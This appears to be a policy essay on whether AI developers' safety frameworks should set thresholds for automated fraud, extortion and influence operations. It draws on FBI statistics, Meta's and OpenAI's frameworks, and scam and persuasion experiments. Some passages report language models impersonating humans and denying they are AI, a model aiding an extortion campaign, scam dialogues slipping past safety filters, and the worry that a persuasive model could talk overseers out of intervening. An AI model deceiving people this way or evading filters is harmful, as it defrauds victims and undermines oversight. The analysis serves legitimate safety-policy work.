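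A developer could reduce this discretion by stating beforehand what result would show that a model has not reached a threshold. For example, it could require 30 consecutive failures on a hardened range, with a generous token budget. That result would show with 95 percent confidence that the model's success rate under those conditions is below about 10 percent. Thirty runs at GPT-6 Astra's median price would cost about $13,000, although failed runs could cost more if they used the whole budget. The developer would have to repeat the test for each new checkpoint, and the test would not rule out a 5 percent success rate, which could still be useful to an attacker with thousands of targets.

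## The case for leaving fraud, extortion and influence to usage policies

The tests behind Astra's Critical rating all concerned breaking into computers. OpenAI deliberately set no High or Critical level for a model that can run a romance scam or blackmail scheme from start to finish. It believes only "a limited number" of abilities could create new risks of severe harm.

Someone can take fraud seriously and still think a safety framework is the wrong way to address it. OpenAI reasoned similarly about influence operations when it dropped persuasion from its own framework. Fraud and extortion are easier to assess than influence operations because people record the losses in money.

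### OpenAI's five criteria

The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* shows that failing any one of the five criteria is enough to exclude a danger.

| Criterion | What it requires | Automated fraud | Automated extortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from the model to severe harm | Doubtful | Passes for attacks on hospitals or power grids, otherwise doubtful |
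| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for that harm | Probably passes | Probably passes |
| Severe | A plausible scenario that ends in severe harm | Fails clearly, unless many losses count together | Same, apart from attacks on hospitals or power grids |
| Net new | An outcome that nobody could achieve at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that nobody can feasibly repair | Mostly fails | Often passes |

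Extortion that starts with hacking already falls under the cyber thresholds, so the dispute is mainly about extortion that needs no hacking, such as threatening to publish someone's intimate photographs.

Testers could try to measure fraud by asking a model to talk volunteers into transferring play money and counting how often it succeeds. But the test might not track real fraud very closely, because the volunteers would know that they weren't risking their savings.

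The net-new criterion only partly supports OpenAI's position. Fraud is ancient, but the criterion also depends on whether the same kind of criminal could have achieved the result at the same scale and cost. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia that force trafficking victims to run investment scams. If one person with a model could match one of these enterprises, that would arguably be new.

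Fraud and extortion differ most on the last criterion, because banks can sometimes return stolen money, but the exposure of a photograph can't be undone. The FBI received more than 75,000 submissions about sexual extortion in 2025, with reported losses of only about $44 million, so money is a poor measure of the harm. Even so, sexual extortion falls short of OpenAI's threshold, which is measured in thousands of deaths and grave injuries.

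So fraud fails most clearly on severity, and its other failures are easier to dispute.

### Other reasons to keep fraud out

One argument is that a framework works because it tracks few categories. Each category adds tests for every major model, reports, and questions for the Safety Advisory Group. If the group had 40 hours to review a release, it could spend about 13 hours on each of three categories but only five on each of eight. This is a good reason to add categories slowly, but it is weak grounds for never adding any. OpenAI's compliance document for SB 53 already covers harmful manipulation and loss of control as well as weapons and hacking.

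Laws, banks and police also deal with fraud, and payments can sometimes be frozen or recalled, which is impossible with a released pathogen. In 2025 the FBI asked banks to freeze payments in 3,900 incidents involving $1.16 billion of attempted theft, and they froze 58 percent of the money. Stopping one fraud can also help to stop the next. In March, a fake email led a home buyer in Missouri to wire over $1.3 million to an account that fraudsters were using, and the FBI had the account frozen. When an Oregon city government sent more than $6 million to the same account in April, the receiving bank already knew about the account and the city's bank recalled the payment.

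These successes cover a small part of the problem. The 3,900 incidents equal less than 1 percent of the fraud complaints the FBI received that year.

Payment Expert (2026) reports that the British financial industry prevented £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud, such as the use of stolen cards, in 2025. That was 70p of every £1 that criminals attempted to steal, and the fraud that succeeded cost £703.4 million. The ratio excludes authorised push payment fraud, in which criminals deceive victims into sending the money themselves. Losses from this type rose 19 percent to £576.4 million, and it is probably the type that a persuasive model would increase most.

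Britain also makes banks reimburse victims of this type of fraud up to £85,000. Seers reports for Reuters that banks returned £354.3 million, about 61 percent of the losses. Reimbursement protects victims, but moves much of the loss to the banks and leaves the criminals with the money.

The remaining argument is that restricting the most advanced models would achieve little because weaker ones can do the same work. The FBI linked 22,364 complaints and $893 million of losses to AI in 2025, before the models of late 2026 existed. The argument is persuasive for writing messages or faking a voice, but less so for running thousands of long deceptions without supervision, which is the ability an end-to-end threshold would cover.

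### How many frauds make a catastrophe

The FBI recorded 452,868 complaints of cyber-enabled fraud, a category that includes extortion, in 2025. Losses totalled $17.7 billion, or about $39,000 per complaint. Tennant's *UK fraud losses close to £1.3bn, reveals new report* gives 248,070 cases of authorised push payment fraud in Britain, an average of about £2,320 each, or $3,115 at the exchange rate Reuters used.

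The table shows how many average cases would add up to SB 53's $1 billion threshold and to OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. It uses $200 billion for OpenAI's threshold, the lowest natural reading of "hundreds of billions".

| Type of case | Average loss | Cases to reach $1 billion | Cases to reach $200 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| US business email compromise (fake payment instructions) | $123,000 | 8,100 | 1.6 million |
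| US cyber-enabled fraud, all types | $39,000 | 25,600 | 5.1 million |
| UK authorised push payment fraud | $3,115 | 321,000 | 64 million |
| US extortion | $1,374 | 728,000 | 146 million |

No ordinary fraud comes close to either figure. Even national totals are small compared with OpenAI's threshold. All the cyber-enabled fraud that Americans reported in 2025 comes to less than 9 percent of $200 billion. FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms* puts all UK payment fraud at £1.28 billion, or about $1.7 billion, which is less than twice what SB 53 requires from a single incident. The AI-related losses in the FBI's figures would fall short of SB 53's amount even if they had all come from one incident.

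The true losses are higher than the FBI's figures, which rely entirely on complaints, as CyberScoop notes, and many victims never complain. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, the bureau also thinks it may be undercounting AI's role, and a victim often can't tell whether a person or a model wrote the messages. But the real total would reach $200 billion only if victims had reported as little as about one dollar in eleven of their losses. That isn't impossible, but the total would still come from a great many separate fraudsters around the world, most of whom may not have used AI.

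### Counting a campaign as one incident

If each victim counts as a separate incident, SB 53 will almost never reach consumer fraud, however much a model steals in total.

The word "incident" could cover more than one payment. The FBI uses it for a bank-account takeover in which criminals make 50 or more transfers to different accounts at once. But that is still a theft from one customer. A campaign against thousands of unrelated people is closer to a "scheme", the word that California's legislators removed in September 2025.

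Even if a court treated a whole campaign as one incident, today's fraud networks would be far too small to reach $1 billion. In December 2025, Indian police and the FBI broke up a call-centre network near Delhi that had taken more than $48.7 million from over 600 Americans, about a twentieth of that amount.

A model could change this. At the network's average of roughly $80,000 per victim, a campaign would need about 12,300 victims to reach $1 billion. A human gang would need to recruit, pay and keep quiet 20 times as many people to do that. A gang whose model handled every conversation with victims would mainly need more computing power and more bank accounts to receive the money. Counting a campaign as one incident would therefore make little difference for fraud as it is now but a large difference for fully automated fraud.

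### Whether small losses add up

Critics of this position reply that total harm matters more than how many people it is spread across. If an insurance company loses $1 billion and 25,600 families lose $39,000 each, the totals are about the same, but most people would think the families' losses are worse, because an insurer can absorb a large loss and many families can't. Some of the victims the FBI contacted about investment scams had been about to spend money they needed for medical treatment, and the FBI referred 38 of those it contacted for suicide intervention.

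This reply is right about the morality. A claim that the harm is less serious can't justify a framework that ignores the second case.

Large fraud losses don't by themselves justify a capability threshold. If they did, there would be a stronger case for thresholds on other technologies, such as cryptocurrency, which featured in $11.4 billion of the losses reported to the FBI, nearly 13 times the AI-related figure. Large losses do show that someone should act against fraud, but that could be a bank, a phone company or the police.

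A better defence of the distinction is that people have time to stop harm that is spread out. A campaign that reaches 25,600 victims evenly over a year reaches about 70 a day. If the developer notices and closes the accounts after a month, about 2,100 people have lost money, but the other 92 percent of the harm never happens. A single $1 billion theft leaves no time to intervene, so precautions have to be in place beforehand.

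The defence depends on victims noticing. In 2025 the FBI warned 3,780 people caught up in cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78 percent of them hadn't known they were being defrauded. These scams show victims fake profits, so victims may not complain until they try to withdraw their money, and by then a campaign could be nearly over.

A model could also commit frauds too quickly for the FBI to freeze the payments. If it completed 12,300 in a weekend, that would be more than three times as many cases as the FBI's freezing team handled in all of 2025. This would be hard to do, because banks' automatic checks would stop some of the payments and the gang would need a great many accounts to receive the rest. But if it happened, the large number of victims would not reduce the harm to each of them.

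A sensible rule would add together the losses that one campaign causes before anyone could realistically stop it, rather than count victims. Under that rule, most present-day fraud and nearly all extortion would still fall below $1 billion, but a fast, fully automated campaign might not. The choice of rule hardly matters for OpenAI's threshold, which is so high that a campaign would need millions of victims to reach it.

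### How developers handle fraud now

Leaving fraud to usage policies means relying on the developer's rules and on how well it enforces them. OpenAI (2025) describes teams that write the policies, monitor how people use its models, act against violators and pass what they learn to safety researchers. SB 53 supports this approach only slightly. Under the text in AGORA, it requires developers to publish any general restrictions on a new frontier model's use, but not to show that they enforce restrictions on ordinary fraud.

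Refusal tests are one way to check the models themselves. OpenAI's report on Astra describes tests built from difficult real conversations, many of which earlier models had handled badly. Graders check whether the response breaks OpenAI's policies. When the model can use tools, they also check what it does, so a model that sends a fraudulent email and then declines the request would fail. OpenAI runs the tests without its other safeguards and reports that Astra handles requests to commit fraud more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

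That is evidence of progress, but it doesn't measure how much fraud gets through. OpenAI warns that error rates on these deliberately hard cases don't represent ordinary use. Many requests in a real fraud would also look innocent. A con man might ask for a friendly message to a widower about his garden, then another the next day, and a model given only one of these requests would have no reason to refuse. OpenAI has a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations, but the reported results concern self-harm and violence.

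Threat reports, in which developers describe the misuse they have found, show that monitoring catches some criminals but can catch them late. The extortionist Anthropic described in August 2025 may have hit at least 17 organisations in about a month. OpenAI has to defend its protections in a Safeguards Report when a model is above a capability threshold, but it doesn't have to do that for fraud.

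No developer appears to have published an estimate of how much fraud its enforcement prevents. Such an estimate would be hard to make, because a criminal who loses one account can open another or switch to a different company's model. But developers could publish simpler figures, such as how many accounts they closed for fraud and how many days passed between the first fraudulent use and the closure. British banks already report each year how much fraud they stopped and how much they missed. Until AI developers publish similar figures, the evidence for relying on usage policies comes mainly from what banks and police have achieved.

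## The case for end-to-end thresholds for fraud and extortion

The main argument for a threshold on automated intrusions is that skilled labour is scarce. Scams also take a lot of labour, most of it conversation, and extortionists have to research each victim and negotiate with them. If a model can do this work, developers arguably have the same reason to set thresholds for fraud and extortion.

### Where the labour goes

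The most detailed evidence is about romance-baiting, in which a scammer befriends or courts someone online for weeks, then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders, mainly from scam compounds in Southeast Asia. Most were low-level workers whom traffickers had forced into the job, and 30 were senior figures such as team leaders and money launderers.

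The researchers divide the scam into three stages. In the "hook", workers message people in bulk and drop the unpromising ones. In the "line", they build trust. In the "sinker", senior staff persuade the victim to invest. In one Myanmar division of about 300 people, 87 percent worked on the hook and the line. The other 13 percent handled the sinker, money laundering, technology and management.

The table shows what automation could do for a division like this. It assumes that every job grows in proportion to the number of victims and that ten people receive and launder the money. The figure of ten is invented.

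| What the model does | Staff needed for the current number of victims | Victims that 300 staff could handle |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 300 | Same as now |
| Finds victims and builds trust | 39 | 7.7 times as many |
| Everything except receiving and laundering money | 10 | 30 times as many |
| Everything | 0 | No limit from staffing |

As with intrusions, the gains are large well before full automation, but the staffing limit disappears only at the end.

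The comparison with hacking is imperfect, though. Skilled hackers are scarce because the skill takes years to learn, whereas scam compounds can quickly train people with no experience. One survivor described copying and pasting from scripts. For a syndicate that wants to double its workforce, the main difficulty is housing and controlling more people and staying on good terms with local authorities. A model doesn't need housing, and using one doesn't create a large compound that police can raid.

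It's unclear how much the threat of raids deters syndicates. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 0.05 percent of perpetrators are caught. They add that existing syndicates are already very profitable and may not want to reorganise. Newcomers without a compound may therefore gain the most from full automation. Much of what they need besides automation is cheap. According to one trafficking victim, a copy of a fake investment site costs a little over $200.

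Extortion usually takes less conversation than romance-baiting, but someone has to find out what each victim can afford and decide how to frighten them. In the extortion campaign that Anthropic reported in August 2025, Claude did much of this work for one criminal. An extortionist also needs something to threaten the victim with, such as stolen files or an intimate photograph, and a model that is good only at conversation may not be able to get it.

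### Meta's fraud outcome

Meta's safety framework is the main precedent for a fraud threshold. SB 53 also covers extortion and theft by false pretense, but only when a single unsupervised incident does catastrophic damage.

In its Frontier AI Framework, Meta (2025) listed three catastrophic outcomes for cybersecurity. The third, Cyber 3, was "widespread economic damage to individuals or corporations via scaled long form fraud and scams". The company described a model that would "automate end-to-end scam flows", including grooming victims, evading detection, working across several platforms and moving the money. The model would have to do this for much less than similar services cost on the black market.

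A model was Critical if it would "uniquely enable" such a scenario, meaning the scenario wouldn't happen without that model. If Meta couldn't reduce the risk, it would stop development and restrict access to a few experts. A model was High if it gave significant uplift without enabling the whole scenario, and Meta would not release it until safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate.

The forum commentary *Meta Frontier AI Framework* calls the threshold for the cyber outcomes very high. The "uniquely enable" test is especially hard to meet for fraud, because criminals already run romance scams without AI. Meta would have had to argue that a much cheaper and larger version of these scams counts as a different scenario.

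Meta's current framework, now called the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, still includes the outcome but words it differently. Meta announced this version on 8 April 2026 in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*.

| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes | Fraud and scams | Fraud, extortion and scams |
| Harm | Widespread economic damage | Large-scale casualties or significant financial loss |
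| What the model automates | The scam from end to end | One or more parts, such as choosing victims, messaging or moving money |
| Baseline | Price of black-market services | Cost or time without frontier AI |
| High | Significant uplift; no release until the risk is moderate | Substantial contribution if deployed; release only with safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| Critical | Uniquely enables the scenario and Meta can't mitigate the risk; development stops | Substantial contribution during development, or uniquely enables the scenario and Meta can't mitigate the risk; development continues only if the risk is acceptable |

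The new version of Meta's policy adds extortion and drops "end-to-end", so it is still a precedent for a fraud threshold, but no longer for one that requires a model to run the whole scam. It gives examples of abilities that could be dangerous on their own, such as managing tens of thousands of realistic accounts, or moving money through chains of accounts while adapting to anti-money-laundering controls.

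Meta includes a risk only if it is plausible, catastrophic, new, and either immediate or impossible to repair. OpenAI's criteria are nearly the same, but fraud qualifies only under Meta's. The most likely reason is that OpenAI requires hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, while Meta puts no figure on "significant financial loss". Meta also owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, where scammers look for victims, so it has more reason than most developers to study scams.

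Fraud still doesn't fit Meta's criteria well. Meta writes that harms that unfold gradually, or that people can partly repair, may belong in its other safety processes. A scam that takes six weeks and ends in a payment that a bank might recall seems to fit that description. Meta could reply that thousands of such scams running at once would overwhelm the banks, but it hasn't made that argument in the framework.

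### How Meta has applied it

For hacking, Meta publishes numerical triggers. For example, if a model solves at least 75 percent of simple exercises in any category, given ten attempts at each, Meta has to give it harder tests. For fraud, staff and outside experts look for the biggest bottlenecks in current scams, then test whether a model could remove them.

For Muse Spark, a model it released in April 2026, Meta hired Charlemagne Labs to analyse the costs and operations of the main kinds of scam, according to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*. Charlemagne concluded that criminals had most to gain from abilities other than conversation, such as automated hacking and reconnaissance.

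This seems to contradict the staffing figures from Myanmar. One explanation is that replacing even a large workforce with a model saves little money if the syndicate pays its captive workers almost nothing. Charlemagne also studied spear phishing, in which criminals send a message tailored to one person. This takes much less conversation than a romance scam. If Charlemagne is right, a threshold based on persuasive conversation would track the wrong ability, at least for established syndicates. The finding is less reassuring about newcomers, who have no captive workers.

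Meta decided that Muse Spark was not High for fraud because its slight advantage in conversation over existing models wouldn't produce the "step change" needed for a catastrophe. In July, Meta could not rule out that the next version, Muse Spark 1.1, was High for cybersecurity as a whole before safeguards. But the large cybersecurity gains described in Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) are in hacking, so Cyber 3 appears not to have triggered any duties by itself so far.

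### Experiments on automated deception

Gressel and colleagues tested whether a model could build trust as well as a person. For seven days, 22 participants exchanged messages with two partners they believed were human. One was a human operator, and the other was a language-model agent the researchers had set up to text like a person.

On standard questionnaires, participants reported more emotional trust in the model than in the human operators (p = 0.007). They also complied with the model's requests 46 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for the human operators.

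The compliance result is less precise than it looks. If each participant received one request from each partner, about ten people complied with the model and four with the humans. The 95 percent confidence intervals would then be about 24 to 68 percent for the model and 5 to 40 percent for the humans. Because the same people talked to both partners, comparing each person's responses could give a more precise estimate of the difference than these overlapping intervals suggest. The experiment is decent evidence that a model can match a human operator at this stage, but weaker evidence that it is more than twice as good.

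In Charlemagne's test for Meta, one model tried to persuade another, playing the victim, to do something such as click a link or install software. The test covered 852 scenarios, including romance scams and spear phishing. The model playing the victim had secret instructions to be sceptical. That same model also rated how believable and consistent the attacker was, and how many turns it remained plausible, up to five.

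The final score is the geometric mean of the three ratings, which is the cube root of their product. A model that gets 80 for believability, 80 for consistency and 20 for staying plausible scores about 50. Muse Spark scored 57.3. The best of the four open-source models tested alongside it, Kimi K2.5, scored 54.0, but its true ability may be higher because the test setup cut off half of its responses.

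| Stage | Gressel and colleagues | Charlemagne's test |
|---|---|---|
| Finding victims | Left out, because researchers supplied the participants | Left out, because the test supplied the scenarios |
| Building trust | Seven days with real people | Up to five turns with a simulated victim |
| Getting the victim to act | Tested through requests | Attempted, but the score measures plausibility |
| Receiving and laundering money | Left out | Left out |

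Both experiments cover the stage of a scam that occupies most of the workers. They leave out the stage where banks have the best chance of stopping the crime, so neither shows a model running a whole scam.

### Illustrative thresholds

OpenAI's High threshold for cyber can be adapted to both crimes. These versions are illustrations, and no developer has adopted them.

For fraud:

> The model removes bottlenecks that now limit the scale of fraud, including by deceiving reasonably cautious people on its own, from first contact until they send money.

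For extortion:

> The model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling extortion, including by automating whole operations against reasonably careful people or organisations, from gaining leverage over them to receiving payment or a refusal.

"Reasonably cautious" serves the same purpose as "reasonably hardened" in OpenAI's version. It excludes a model that can fool only people who would believe anyone, and it is just as hard to define. In the fraud version, the operation ends when the victim sends money, because the loss has then occurred. In the extortion version, it can end with the victim refusing to pay, because the victim may still suffer when the criminal publishes the photographs.

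| Case | Fraud | Extortion |
|---|---|---|
| A romance-baiting division that gives the hook and the line to a model | Fairly strong evidence, through the general test | Little evidence |
| A lawful debt-collection or sales agent | Its work isn't fraud, but the underlying model may cross | Its work isn't extortion, but the underlying model has some of the abilities |
| A model that does everything except receive payment | Crosses, unless accounts are the real bottleneck | Crosses |

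### The romance-baiting division

Suppose the Myanmar division replaces its 261 junior workers with a model and keeps its 39 senior staff. The model hasn't automated a whole deception, since a human still persuades the victim to invest. But it has removed most of the staffing needed to scale the operation, so it could meet the threshold based on the threshold's opening words alone, as a model can under OpenAI's cyber threshold.

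The human takeover is also weak evidence of what the model could do. Gressel and colleagues found that the compounds require junior workers to hand a victim to a manager after winning the victim's trust. Managers might keep that rule for a model simply because they want to control the money. To find out whether the model needs the managers, testers would have to let it continue into the investment stage.

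The evidence for extortion is much thinner. After weeks of intimate conversation, the division may well have secrets or photographs it could use for blackmail. But a model that is good at getting people to like it isn't necessarily good at judging how much pressure will make someone pay rather than go to the police.

### The lawful agent

An AI debt-collection agent contacts thousands of strangers, keeps track of what each one says, responds to their excuses and gets many of them to pay. An AI sales agent does much the same with people who owe nothing. Neither is committing fraud if the debts are real and the agents tell the truth.

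The model behind the agent may still cross the fraud threshold, because a capability threshold concerns what a model could do with its refusals switched off. Suppose a company's debt-collection agent recovers money from 30 percent of the people it contacts. If a criminal gives the same model a list of people and invented debts, the model can use nearly all of the same skills, and it may have no way to check whether the debts exist.

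Extortion has a similar problem. "Pay by Friday or I will send these pictures to your wife" is easy to recognise as extortion. "Pay by Friday or we will take you to court" is usually a lawful demand when the debt is genuine, but a criminal who has invented both the debt and the lawsuit can send exactly the same message.

This is a drawback of the proposal, since a model persuasive enough to be commercially useful would probably also rate High. The rating itself wouldn't ban the lawful agent. Any harm to a collection agency would depend on the safeguards, and a developer could ask the agency to identify itself and, where the law requires a licence, to show that it holds one.

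### The model that can't receive payment

Suppose a gang uses a model to persuade 1,000 people to send $5,000 each, for a total of $5 million, but a human has to supply the bank accounts. The model would probably fall short of the full scenario in Meta's 2025 wording, which included moving the money. It could still count under Meta's current wording and the illustrative one.

The argument for including this model is that victims lose their money whoever owns the accounts, and that criminals can hire people to launder it. The opposing argument is that the supply of accounts may be what limits the gang. If each victim loses $5,000 and the bank closes each account after it has received $50,000, the gang needs 100 accounts for 1,000 victims and 10,000 accounts for 100,000 victims. With a model that can't provide accounts, the gang would still be limited by how many it could get.

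A developer could deal with this by splitting the threshold. If a model could handle every conversation but no money, the developer would closely monitor accounts that use it to contact large numbers of people. If the model could also open accounts and move funds past bank controls, the developer would apply the full set of High safeguards. This would reserve the strictest safeguards for where full automation matters most, but it would give less protection if laundering services became cheap and plentiful.

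The split makes less sense for extortion. Criminals can take payment in cryptocurrency, which spares them some of the work of finding bank accounts. The threat also harms the victim before any money moves, so a model that finds the material, makes the threat and negotiates has done almost everything that hurts the victim.

### Measuring the ability

Critics can fairly object that nobody has a good test for these thresholds, and Meta's results are the best evidence for this. Muse Spark 1.1 was much better than its predecessor at hacking exercises, and Meta reports general improvement across many subjects. But it scored 5.1 on social engineering, compared with 57.3 for its predecessor and 1.2 for GPT-5.5.

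The newer model is unlikely to have lost nearly all its ability to hold a plausible conversation. Meta doesn't explain the drop in its account of the test, and it omits the earlier score from its summary table, which suggests that the two scores aren't comparable. Perhaps the newer models didn't fully comply or stopped partway through, although Meta says it scored only prompts that models didn't refuse. If a developer had set a fraud threshold at a score of 50, the older model would have crossed it, but its more capable successor would have scored well below it and been judged safe.

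Tests on real people are more convincing but slow. Testers would need about 290 people in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between a 20 percent success rate and a 30 percent one. If each conversation lasts a week or more, a developer couldn't repeat the test for every new checkpoint. A run on a hardened cyber range, by contrast, cost a few hundred dollars and finished within days.

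Measuring human time per victim would be cheaper. Testers could have a novice use the model on 100 volunteers who have agreed to a study that may deceive them, then record how many minutes the novice spends on each. If the novice needs ten minutes per person and wins as much trust as trained operators do, the model has removed most of the labour. The result wouldn't show how much money a real criminal would make, but OpenAI's High threshold for cyber doesn't require testers to predict profits either.

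The strength of this objection therefore depends on what the threshold is for. A developer can't yet measure fraud well enough to justify an automatic halt at a particular score, but it can probably do so well enough to decide that a model needs closer monitoring.

### Safeguards

Of the safeguards that High requires, protection against malicious users matters most for fraud, and the evidence on whether it works is mixed.

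Muse Spark complied with 68.8 percent of the social-engineering requests in Charlemagne's test without system-level safeguards. Meta found that compliance fell to between 0.1 and 0.4 percent with them. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 complied about as rarely, while Gemini 3.1 Pro complied 13.1 percent of the time.

By contrast, filters from Meta, Google and OpenAI detected none of the romance-baiting dialogues that Gressel and colleagues ran through them. The researchers think this is because the messages look harmless. Safeguards can apparently stop a model from fulfilling a recognisable scam request, but are less effective against a patient criminal who never reveals the scam.

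A fraud threshold would need safeguards that monitor an account's behaviour over weeks, because one customer who runs 400 affectionate conversations under 30 different names is suspicious even if every message is kind. These safeguards would require keeping and analysing records of private conversations, including those of lonely people who use a model for company, so the threshold would reduce privacy as well as cost money.

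Requiring models to admit that they are AI would be less intrusive. Gressel and colleagues found that systems from all the major vendors they tested would impersonate humans and deny being AI, even when asked to disclose it. An honest debt collector would lose little if its agent had to disclose that it was AI. The rule would hinder romance scams, because they depend on victims believing they are talking to a person. It would do less against a criminal posing as a bank, because customers already expect banks to use automated assistants.

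None of this helps once people can download a model and run it themselves. A High rating for fraud might effectively prevent a developer from publishing a model's weights, since the developer couldn't monitor the copies. That restriction would be hard to justify if criminals already had a model nearly as good. In April 2026 they apparently did, since Kimi K2.5 scored close to Muse Spark. A developer could therefore compare its model with the best one available for download, and apply the full duties only if its own model needs much less human help to run a scam or an extortion campaign.

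## Thresholds for automated influence operations

OpenAI set thresholds for persuasion in December 2023 and dropped them in April 2025. Google DeepMind introduced one for harmful manipulation five months later. Both companies looked at how well a model can change people's minds, which is only part of an influence operation.

### Persuasion in OpenAI's 2023 framework

In the beta version of its framework, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. The company reasoned that strong persuasion, such as a one-to-one conversation or a polished podcast, is rare because it takes people a lot of effort, whereas a model could produce any persuasion within its ability for almost nothing. OpenAI therefore graded models by the level of human persuasion they could match.

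| Level | How persuasive the model's content is | Why OpenAI drew the line there |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Like a low-quality article | Such articles are already common and have little effect |
| Medium | Like an op-ed from a reputable outlet, or a conversation with an ordinary person | Similar to hiring a large, very cheap, moderately skilled workforce |
| High | Like a "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections |
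| Critical | Enough to convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest | Could help to control states, extract secrets and interfere with democracy |

The High level is hard to interpret. A politician who transforms a country might count as a change agent, but much of her influence comes from her fame and party, which a model can't reproduce by writing well.

None of the levels required a model to run a campaign. OpenAI came closer in its model autonomy category, where it worried about "scaled misuse" that could adapt and evade attempts to shut it down, but that category's higher levels dealt with AI research and self-copying. A model that could run 500 fake accounts would probably have counted as Medium, and OpenAI allowed itself to release Medium models.

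### The removal and the reaction

OpenAI's recent models had reached Medium for persuasion by April 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks*. Version 2 of the framework then removed the category. OpenAI argued that persuasion didn't fit its criteria and pointed to its work on society-wide remedies. It sits on the steering committee of C2PA, which develops ways to record where digital content came from, and had supported state bills on the same subject in Florida and California. Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at the company, told Axios that the framework was meant for catastrophic risks and was "not the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI".

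Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected reactions to the change in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, called the change a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a researcher in AI ethics, said it ignored context, since persuasion may be especially dangerous to children, people who know little about AI, and people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be troubling if companies gave risks less priority just as AI systems were "inching up" on them. The Medium rating partly supports her concern, though Medium was two levels below Critical.

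The writer Zvi Mowshowitz made a more detailed case in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He accepts that a framework can reasonably leave out harms that people can deal with after they start, but he objects that persuasion may stop people from dealing with the harm it causes. A sufficiently persuasive model could convince its users, and perhaps other AI systems, that nothing was wrong and nobody needed to intervene. He doesn't think any society-wide response could cope with a model at the old Critical level.

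Mowshowitz also objected that OpenAI didn't even keep persuasion as a research category. This is probably the hardest criticism to answer. OpenAI created research categories for abilities that fail its criteria for tracking but could still contribute to severe harm. Failing those criteria explains why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, but not why OpenAI left it off the research list.

An AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI, whom Goldman and Kahn don't name, gave the best defence of the decision. He said that persuasion is difficult to test before release, and that it is more amorphous and ambivalent than help with weapons or hacking. People can use the same skill to spread a false rumour or to correct one. Researchers at Cornell and MIT, for instance, found that conversations with a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories. After release, the developer can see who is running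 a campaign and what they are saying. These are good reasons not to block a model because of its persuasion score, but weaker reasons to stop measuring persuasion.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has since provided better measurements, from four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 text conversations. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked with a human or an AI for a median of about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The researchers compared the results with those of people who had chatted about a neutral subject.

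| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them later practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place, but they still finished 4.1 points behind.

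In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by about 7p, while AI increased it by about 21p.

On OpenAI's old scale, these models are above Medium, because they were more persuasive than trained persuaders, not just typical people. They are a long way from Critical. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with humans. AI therefore failed to win over about half of them, on questions where changing their minds required no sacrifice. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is also a very small sacrifice. The experiments don't show whether the models reached High, since nobody knows how to compare a 14-minute chat with a country-wide change agent.

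When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. They also could no longer detect an effect on donations about four and a half months after the donation experiment.

This supports OpenAI's view that people can recover from persuasion, and it counts somewhat against Mowshowitz's fear that the effects might lock themselves in, at least for the models in the study. It is less reassuring about elections, because a voter who is persuaded just before voting can't take the vote back when the effect wears off.

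### Persuasion and automation

An automation test would measure whether a model can run an influence campaign on its own, whereas a persuasion test measures how much a message or conversation persuades its recipient. Testers would give the model a political aim, then watch whether it can choose an audience, create accounts with believable histories, post, answer replies, notice what works, and replace accounts that the platform removes.

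A model could do well on a test of persuasion and badly on a test of running an influence operation. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited and paid the people their models talked to, so the models never had to find an audience or avoid detection by a platform. Conversely, a model might keep thousands of accounts going for months without changing anybody's mind.

Holding many conversations at once could speed up an influence campaign more than being more persuasive would, as an invented example shows. Suppose one side is losing a referendum by 10,000 votes, so it has to persuade just over 5,000 of the other side's voters to switch. If one conversation in twenty changes a vote, the campaign needs about 100,000 conversations. At 14 minutes each, that is nearly six weeks of full-time work for 100 people. A model twice as persuasive as a human would halve the number of conversations. A model that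 is no more persuasive than a human but can hold 10,000 conversations at once could finish all 100,000 in under two and a half hours.

An automated operation would still need 100,000 voters who were willing to talk to the model. Automation removes the shortage of staff, but it doesn't make voters more interested in a 14-minute argument about a referendum.

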